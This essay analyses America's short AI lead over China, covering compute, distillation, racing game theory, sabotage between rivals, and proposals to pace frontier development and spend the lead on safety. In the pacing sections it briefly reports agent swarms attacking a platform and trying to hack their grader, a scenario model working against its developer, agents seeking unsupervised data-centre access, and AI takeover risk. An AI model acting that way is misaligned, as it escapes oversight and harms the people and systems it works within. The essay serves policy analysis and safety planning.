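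AI may not have caused this acceleration either. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may have solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used its larger stock of compute. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation.

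Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

In September, before METR's assessment, Epoch AI's JS Denain said that the labs' published data were not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). The case for such acceleration is stronger now. Research at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is the most likely main cause, but it is still unclear whether the effect will keep compounding.

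None of these figures cover a Chinese developer, so we can't tell from them how the acceleration affects the national lead. The measured lag will give some indication. If the frontier's pace doubles, so that effective compute grows 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold, a follower whose deficit in effective compute stays constant should lag by half as long. If the lag stayed at seven months, the deficit would have grown from about fivefold to about 24-fold.

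### Keeping the best models internal

Competitors can't distil a model they have no access to, so a company could try to protect its lead by using its best model only for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI may end up doing this anyway for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and are struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

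Withholding every model would free chips for research but cost too much revenue. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on compute for running models and $4.1 billion on compute for research and training. Using all of that compute for research and training would have increased the research and training total by about two-thirds, adding roughly two months of lead at g = 15. But the company would have given up $4.5 billion in revenue, which investors would have had to replace.

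A company is more likely to withhold only its newest model and keep selling an older one. Chinese developers could still distil the older model, so the protection would be only partial. If one American company did this alone, it would also lose customers to the other two.

The public would wait longer for the benefits, though not for all of them. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and everyone can read the proof. But hospitals and software companies would be unable to use the model on their own problems. Mills describes a compromise in which companies sell products for fields such as science and enterprise work but keep the underlying model to themselves.

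A withheld model can still be stolen. It may even be a more tempting target, since a foreign government has no lawful way to get anything similar. Withholding therefore makes most sense for a company that can protect its weights and gains more from using a model for research than from selling access to it.

### Money, data and electricity

American firms invested $490 billion in AI in 2025 and Chinese firms $98 billion, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). The United States also attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI, and China 5%. Revenue can reinforce this advantage, because a company with a better model gets more customers and can buy more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted that this could continue,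 because there was not enough compute.

Money mostly helps by buying compute, so counting both as separate advantages would count much of the same lead twice. Capital is also easier to replace than chips, because a government can fund its developers directly. AI investment still exceeds revenue in both countries, so the American advantage in capital depends on investors who can withdraw if they lose confidence that their investments will pay off.

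Better data has been very valuable, but much of it is easy to copy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the datasets, which anyone could have downloaded, made training 12 times more efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times more efficient.

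Data from users is harder to get because a competitor has to attract its own users. It could help American companies most in office work and programming, where they have many paying customers. China may do better in video and robotics. Qi points to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. ByteDance makes some of the best video-generating models, though there is no public proof that it trained them on users' videos. Qi also expects China's factories to produce data that America lacks. User data therefore seems more likely to give each country a lead in different products than to preserve one overall lead.

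China has a large advantage in electricity. It generated 10,707 terawatt-hours in 2025, compared with America's 4,670. Its annual generation has grown by more than 2,500 terawatt-hours since 2019, while America's has grown by 221. At the end of 2025, its power cost $0.08 per kilowatt-hour on average, less than half the American price of $0.18.

But cheap power makes little difference to the cost of AI. An H100 that needs 1.4 kilowatts would use about $2,200 of electricity a year at the American price and $1,000 at the Chinese one. The yearly saving is about 4% of the price of a similar chip.

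The amount of power available matters more. Running America's roughly 14 million H100-equivalents all year would take about 170 terawatt-hours, nearly 4% of the country's electricity generation. Running China's 2 million would take 0.2% of China's. If America's stock grew 3.3-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, it would need about 40% of today's generation after two years. More efficient chips will reduce that figure, but electricity could limit the growth of America's stock long before it limits China's.

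### Whether adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their own economies. This process, which Ding calls diffusion, takes decades because businesses have to redesign their work and train people. A country therefore benefits more from a wide pool of ordinary engineers than from a few brilliant inventors.

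Ding's historical cases show that the most innovative country in a new industry does not always become the leading industrial power. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake America because of its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding attributes its failure to do so largely to America's wider use of computers and larger supply of software engineers.

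On this theory, a few months' lead in frontier models matters much less than how well a country uses AI. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as a bet on adoption and America's as a bet on frontier capability.

The available figures do not show China winning that bet. In Microsoft's first estimates, a much larger share of working-age people used AI in America than in China, and the American share has grown since. The same estimates imply that China had more users, about 150 million to America's nearly 60 million, because it has over four times as many working-age people. But productivity depends more on the share of workers who use AI well than on the total number of users.

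These figures offer little evidence about factories, where China's lead in robotics could help it most. Law and public opinion matter too. Two Chinese rulings have held that employers can't lay off workers because of AI, which reduces the incentive to automate. In the United States, seven in ten people oppose building AI data centres in their area.

The best objection to Ding is that AI could handle much of its own adoption. An AI agent can already rewrite a company's software, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory or train its staff. If agents can replace many of the engineers a country would otherwise have to train, adoption could take years instead of decades. The country with the best agents and the chips to run them would then gain most, and a lead in automated AI research would strengthen that advantage.

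So far, the economic evidence fits Ding's view better. In May 2026 JPMorganChase found that the productivity gains investors were counting on had not yet appeared in economy-wide figures. But a government or company can use a new model for hacking or AI research within days, and in those areas a lead of a few months may matter a great deal. Ding's argument is strongest for the wider economy, where a follower can gain more from using a slightly older model well than the leader gains from a better one that few businesses have learned to use.

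## Choosing whether to race on a short lead

A country races when it puts speed before caution to reach a capability before its rival. A developer that releases a model every two months may still run every safety test it thinks worthwhile. It starts racing only when it skips one because someone else might get there first.

Supporters of racing usually hope to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that a country racing for this advantage prioritizes slowing its competitors and avoiding rules that would slow its own developers.

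### How long the lead lasts and what it is worth

The decision depends mainly on whether the country would still be ahead if it took its time, and on how much it would lose if its rival reached the capability a few months earlier.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. The country scores 100 if it reaches the capability first and safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival reaches the capability first and safely, the country scores 90 when being first matters little and 10 when it matters a lot. The risk of disaster is 5% if the country is careful and 15% if it races. With a durable lead, the country comes first 95% of the time if it is careful and 99% if it races. With a fragile lead, it comes first 60% of the time if it is careful and 80% if it races.

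| Lead | Value of a few months | Score if careful | Score if racing | Strategy this favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | Small | 95 | 85 | Take time, and work on adoption |
| Durable | Large | 91 | 84 | Protect the lead and use some of it for safety |
| Fragile | Small | 91 | 83 | Accept that the rival will catch up, and prepare for it |
| Fragile | Large | 61 | 70 | Race, unless the rival will agree to hold back |

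Racing scores higher than being careful only in the last row, where being careful scores 0.95 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10) = 61. Even there, racing is better only if the rival doesn't respond. If the rival races too and the odds of coming first fall back to 60%, the score drops to 54, lower than if both had been careful.

The United States at the end of 2026 doesn't fit into just one row. Its lead is short, but its advantage in compute could sustain it for years. A lead of a few months matters little in most of the economy but may matter a great deal in hacking and automated AI research. The answers can also change quickly. In late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow.

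### Trading safety for speed

The example takes the danger of racing as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much danger competitors would choose if each responded to the others. Their model has four rules:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first.
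3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity, e, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The safest the leader can be without losing is therefore

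s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, the second team's is 1.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin divided by the enmity, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If it chose 0.8 instead, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 from overtaking and 0.4 from waiting. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Doubling the leader's margin to 0.6 would bring the chance back to 40%.

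In this model, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team and on how much the second team fears losing, but not on the leader's own capability. A very advanced developer with a close competitor is therefore more dangerous than a mediocre one that is far ahead.

### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than willingness to take risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

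| Enmity (e) and importance of ability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. Once two teams know that the contest is close, both cut their precautions. When everyone's capability is public, more competitors also raise the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 53% with three and 67% with five. This is a reason to worry about competition among the three leading American companies, which are closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese competitors.

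People seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which each unsafe choice raised their own risk of a setback. Their taste for risk alone did not explain their choices, which also depended on whether they had fallen behind, their opponent's risk-taking and their own early habits. A game is weak evidence about governments, but this one suggests that a follower may become reckless before the leader does.

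Rivals sometimes have good reason to let each other see their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 model gives a different result because its teams can't make agreements, so they use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Rivals that want to keep an agreement need information to check that the other side is keeping it too. In practice they get it late, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

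### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner. Teams can't copy, sabotage or negotiate with each other, and they choose their level of safety once instead of learning more about it as they go. The margin is in abstract units, so the formula can't convert a seven-month lead into a chance of disaster.

Diffusion would affect the leader's safety in two opposite ways. It would reduce safety by shrinking the leader's margin, Δ. It would also increase safety by lowering enmity, e, because losing is less painful when the loser will soon have the same capability. If Δ and e both halved, the leader's safety would stay the same. The danger grows if capabilities spread quickly while governments still believe that the winner takes everything, because the margin then shrinks but the enmity doesn't.

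### The best case for racing

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". On this view, AI far beyond human ability could arrive soon, a country's security would depend on who controlled it first, and China would pursue it whatever America did. America should therefore build quickly while guarding model weights and restricting access to chips. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

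Supporters of racing have a good reply to the objection that speed is dangerous. Safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing the frontier may also slow safety research. Automated AI research strengthens the case for racing, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can also win by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on. China is ahead here, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. But this is an argument for releasing better American open models, which the United States could do without pushing the frontier any faster.

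### Why a sprint may win little

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. If AI improves in many steps, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but could not dominate one at level 29. A follower can steal weights or distil a model to avoid falling that far behind. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build even with a better model.

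Faster development can hurt safety research even if that research needs frontier models. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. Reducing some dangers, such as a war to stop a rival from getting ahead, also requires diplomacy and new laws, which take time however good the models are.

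Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own example shows how hard it is to argue a government out of racing. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the dangers, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each country should still race whatever the other does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. The conclusion changes only if a shared race is worse than losing, or if one country's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back. They rely mainly on the second possibility.

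### How much of a sprint helps the follower

Both sides of this argument tend to treat the follower's speed as fixed. But a follower that learns from the leader speeds up when the leader does. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's speed as

a + δG,

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by borrowing.

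Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is about six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower has less to borrow as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, these figures imply that borrowing provides about 80% of the follower's progress, with a = 0.20 and δ = 0.133. The table shows what happens over the next year if the leader changes its pace, with progress measured in months at the leader's normal speed.

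| Leader's pace for a year | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap after a year | Months the leader could then stop and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Normal | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Double | 24 | 18 | 12 | 16 |

A leader that doubles its speed for a year makes 12 extra months of progress, and the follower gets 6 of them. In a second year of sprinting, the follower would get about 90% of the extra progress. The gap in capability doubles in the first year, which matters if some capability threshold is close. But the lead in calendar months dips below 5 and then returns to 6, so the follower reaches each new capability about as soon after the leader as before.

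The 80% is an inference from two rough judgements, and nobody has measured it. If borrowing provided only half of the follower's progress, the follower would get a little over a third of the extra progress in the first year. A leader that kept its new models internal would also give away less than one that released them immediately.

### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Trump said America was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge.

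Slowing down does reduce the lead. In the table, a year at half speed halves the gap and cuts how long the leader could later stop without being caught from 12 months to 8. But the follower slows down too, because it has less to copy. It can overtake only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower can through its own research, which in this example is a fifth of the leader's normal speed. So a long halt by one country would lose it the lead, but a moderate slowdown would only shrink it. The leader has less room to slow down if Chinese developers rely less on borrowing. If borrowing provided half of their progress, they would catch a stopped leader in about eight months and could eventually overtake one that moved at less than half speed.

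Trump's slogan also makes sense only if the race has a finish line, after which the follower's progress no longer matters. Without one, winning means staying ahead indefinitely and accepting the dangers of racing for just as long. Trump argued that winning would help to deal with the risks of AI. It may reduce the risk that China misuses AI, but it would not reduce the risk that an American company loses control of its own model.

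Trump accepted some forms of caution. By the end of the month, he and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Beijing also rejected the slowdown, calling the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi Xijia (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, but his suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, so China would have lost some of its means of catching up while being asked to wait.

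### When a rival can sabotage the leader

Rivals may stop a country that seems about to win the AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would disable any project that aimed at dominance. They would have a reason to act first because the leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have them at its mercy. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

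They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A rival would begin by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its weights or training data through well-placed or coerced insiders. Next it could openly hack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre needs. As a last resort it could bomb the building or threaten something else the leading country values. Moving data centres underground would give little protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still get in.

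Sabotage is possible, as the United States and Israel showed with their cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It is less certain that a rival would go through with it. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. That condition is hard to meet for automated AI research, which can run in the same data centres as ordinary commercial work. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake other work for one and attack it.

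A short lead gives the follower less reason to attack if it expects to catch up soon, but much more reason if it believes the next few months will be decisive. Leaders therefore make sabotage more likely when they say that winning in AI means winning overall.

### Negotiating while ahead

The remaining option is for the leader to offer mutual limits while it still has an advantage. If both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, neither gains on the other. Gan illustrates the incentives with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race, but a country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. A 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A government might still want a higher chance, because cheating would succeed about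 two times in three.

The leader's advantage gives it time to respond if the follower cheats on a pause. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A country whose lead depends on chips should therefore find an agreement easier to enforce before its rival closes the gap in compute. The time to catch up also shrinks during the pause if both countries keep adding chips, falling to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

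But the follower may refuse a halt that would keep it in second place. Beijing's response in September suggests that it would want something in return, and relaxed chip controls would be an obvious request. Relaxing them would give America less time to respond to cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

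In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. They also warn that the science of verification is still young. A government that expects to race for now but might want an agreement later should pay for that research today, because it can't make a credible offer without a way to check compliance.

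## Spending a short lead on safety

A developer that is months ahead can slow down and still reach each new capability first, though by a smaller margin. If the best Chinese model trails by eight months, the leading American companies could use some of that time to test their next models, train them to behave better and protect their weights. AI researchers call this "spending" or "burning" the lead.

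Spending a lead on safety appeals even to people who want America to develop AI quickly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Countries in a tight race would drop their precautions for fear of being overtaken, so a longer lead leaves more room for caution.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an American company spends its short lead on safety. The company suspects that its newest model is working against it. Although a Chinese competitor is only months behind, the company shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The government gives it other American companies' chips to make up for the lost time.

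Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans in 2025 by how much time they would provide for safety work. Plan A relies on a strong international agreement and gives about ten years. In Plan B the US government makes a longer lead a national priority, which gives one to three years. In Plan C the leading company can use only its own lead of some months. In Plan D the company is unwilling to use its lead for safety, and a few worried employees do what they can. Without more help from governments, American companies at the end of 2026 are between C and D.

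### Amodei's proposals

Pacing is the current term for slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, and gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

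The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

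*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of automated AI research. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

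### Work that would fill the time

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or attack computers on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the behavior directly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

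*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes between making AI safer, measuring how dangerous it is, and holding back capabilities when necessary. Holding back is useful mainly because it gives people time for the other two.

Security should probably come first, because a theft could wipe out the lead that gives developers time for other safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could even leave America with a larger lead later, since China would have less chance to steal the most powerful models.

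Some of the remaining work is practical, such as building monitors that catch agents seeking unsupervised access to a data centre and limiting the information those agents can exchange. Companies can decide in advance who has the authority to shut down a model, and rehearse what to do if a training run produces something stronger than expected. They can also choose designs that are less efficient but easier to supervise, such as models that reason in language people can follow.

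Alignment research is harder to schedule. In a few months, a team can find out why a model cheats, retrain it and test whether the fix holds in unfamiliar situations. The team is much less likely to discover a method that will still work on a system far more intelligent than its designers.

### What the proposed delays would achieve

The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026).

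| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait before a new model may help build the next | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI research rapidly speeds itself up |

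Anthropic's six-week delay gains so little time because the rest of its research continues. Staff can keep running experiments, so the training run should start later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the time gained, but even a week would be small compared with the six-week delay.

A waiting period gains more because it applies to every new model. During each wait, researchers have to keep using the previous model, which slows them down most when each model is much better than the last. The waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a larger one when AI is rapidly improving itself, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

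These figures are medians of wide ranges. They also make the 60 to 90 day wait look better than it is, because Lifland assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

A wait that applies only inside the company creates another problem. The developer could sell its new model while its own researchers were still waiting to use it. That gives the public time to adapt, which the AI Futures Project counts as a benefit. But a Chinese developer that got access through a reseller could use the model for research before the company that built it could. Extending the wait to outside customers would prevent this, but the developer would lose revenue.

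A cap on research compute slows progress immediately. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would cut the research to less than a quarter of its former size and leave the rest of the compute for customers and safety work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally combine them, to get both the immediate effect of caps and the later effect of waiting periods.

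Either rule needs someone to check how a company uses its chips, because the company could break a waiting period on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland makes this argument in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would log every job, classify it, publish the totals and let an outside auditor verify them. On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

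### A budget for an eight-month lead

An eight-month lead does not give America eight months to spend. The allowances below are rough judgements.

| Item | Months |
|---|---|
| Measured lead | 8 |
| Allowance for measurement error | −2 |
| Unreleased models | 0 |
| Reserve against theft | −2 |
| Available if all the leading American companies slow down | 4 |
| Available to one company if its American rivals keep going | About 1 |

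The first deduction accounts for differences between tests, which have given estimates of the same model's lag that differ by several months. Unreleased models could make the true lead longer or shorter, so a planner who hasn't seen both sides' unreleased models shouldn't assume they make it longer.

The reserve against theft is two months, which is the average loss given a one-in-four chance of losing all eight months of the lead. It serves more as a reminder of the risk than as protection, because two months in reserve would not help if spies stole the newest model's weights.

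The last row matters most for a company like Anthropic, whose American rivals are close enough to overtake it soon if it slows down alone. The country would keep its lead, but the danger would remain because a rival would build the risky model on the original schedule.

The 60 to 90 day wait would delay automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that delay would use about half of the measured lead and roughly the whole four-month budget. The 14-day wait would use about one month. A year's delay from the compute cap would put China ahead.

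### The gap after slowing down

However, Chinese developers would probably slow down too if American companies did. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued on 1 December that planners should estimate how large the gap would be in that case. They separate what Chinese developers produce with their own chips, people and data from what those developers get from America.

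A slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to distil and copy, but smugglers could still deliver chips to them, and data suppliers could still sell them practice environments.

Gan's model, in which a follower borrows from the leader, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the lead is eight months and American companies make eight months of progress in a year instead of twelve.

| Share of Chinese progress that is borrowed | Gap after a year | Lead spent |
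|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Half | 5.2 months | 2.8 months |
| 80% | 5.7 months | 2.3 months |

If Chinese developers borrow at least half of their progress, the slowdown shortens the lead by less than three months, which is within the budget. The United States as a whole could therefore probably wait 60 to 90 days, provided that every leading American company did so. But nobody has measured how much of their progress Chinese developers borrow, and borrowing may fall more slowly than assumed in the model, because they could continue learning from models already on sale.

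Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to block than most other leaks. Blocking more of it before a slowdown would give America a longer lead to spend on safety. But each leak that Washington closes also makes China's remaining progress more homegrown, so an American slowdown would slow it less.

### Paying with compute instead of months

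American companies can also use their extra chips for safety. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a compute advantage of about nine to one matters more than a few months' lead in research. Estimates that count the chips China rents abroad are lower. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

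An American company could give up that extra speed and still keep up. In Larsen and Dean's example, a Chinese company has 3.5 times less compute and puts 64% of it into capabilities research. The American company could match that with about 18% of its own compute (64/3.5), only slightly more than their proposed cap of 15%. Against a Chinese national project with half as much compute as the American company, it would need to use 32%.

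Parrack also doubts that full speed is the fastest way to develop AI. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If slower work prevents such setbacks, it delays development less than it appears to.

A company could take the compute for safety from serving customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among all three uses. Moving chips from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it uses none of the lead. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving these chips early lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers either figure by at most one more percentage point.

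The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, and real companies need customers to pay for their next chips. But the result suggests that a government should ask how much compute companies use for safety before asking them to slow down. The AI Futures Project would do both by requiring companies to use perhaps 25% of their compute for safety research and 70% for customers. To stop companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, it would make them publish most of the code and results, which competitors could then use.

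### Whether a few months can make AI safe

Lifland's main objection to Amodei is that America's lead is far too short. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and that only a deal that includes China could provide that much time. Lifland would have America pause capabilities research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, Lifland would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

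Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei would restrain China in other ways and believes America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise thinks people who expect pacing to hand victory to China misread China's capabilities.

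The AI Futures Project uses example figures to illustrate what a purely American slowdown might achieve. In its example, racing through the automation of AI research carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, while careful regulation that still keeps America ahead of China might reduce this to about 40%. That reduction would be well worth giving up several months of lead, but a 40% chance of disaster would still be intolerable.

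*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, sets out the group's long-term recommendation. In its Plan A, which follows the same approach as Greenblatt's, the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Data centres keep growing, but the two governments hold back algorithmic progress and require companies to publish their AI research. Publication makes cheating easier to spot and weakens companies' incentive to race.

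In a LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic feared that open publication would help someone find a much more efficient algorithm, which could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict the research to people with security clearances. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. The plan's defenders still have to explain what would happen if such an algorithm were found.

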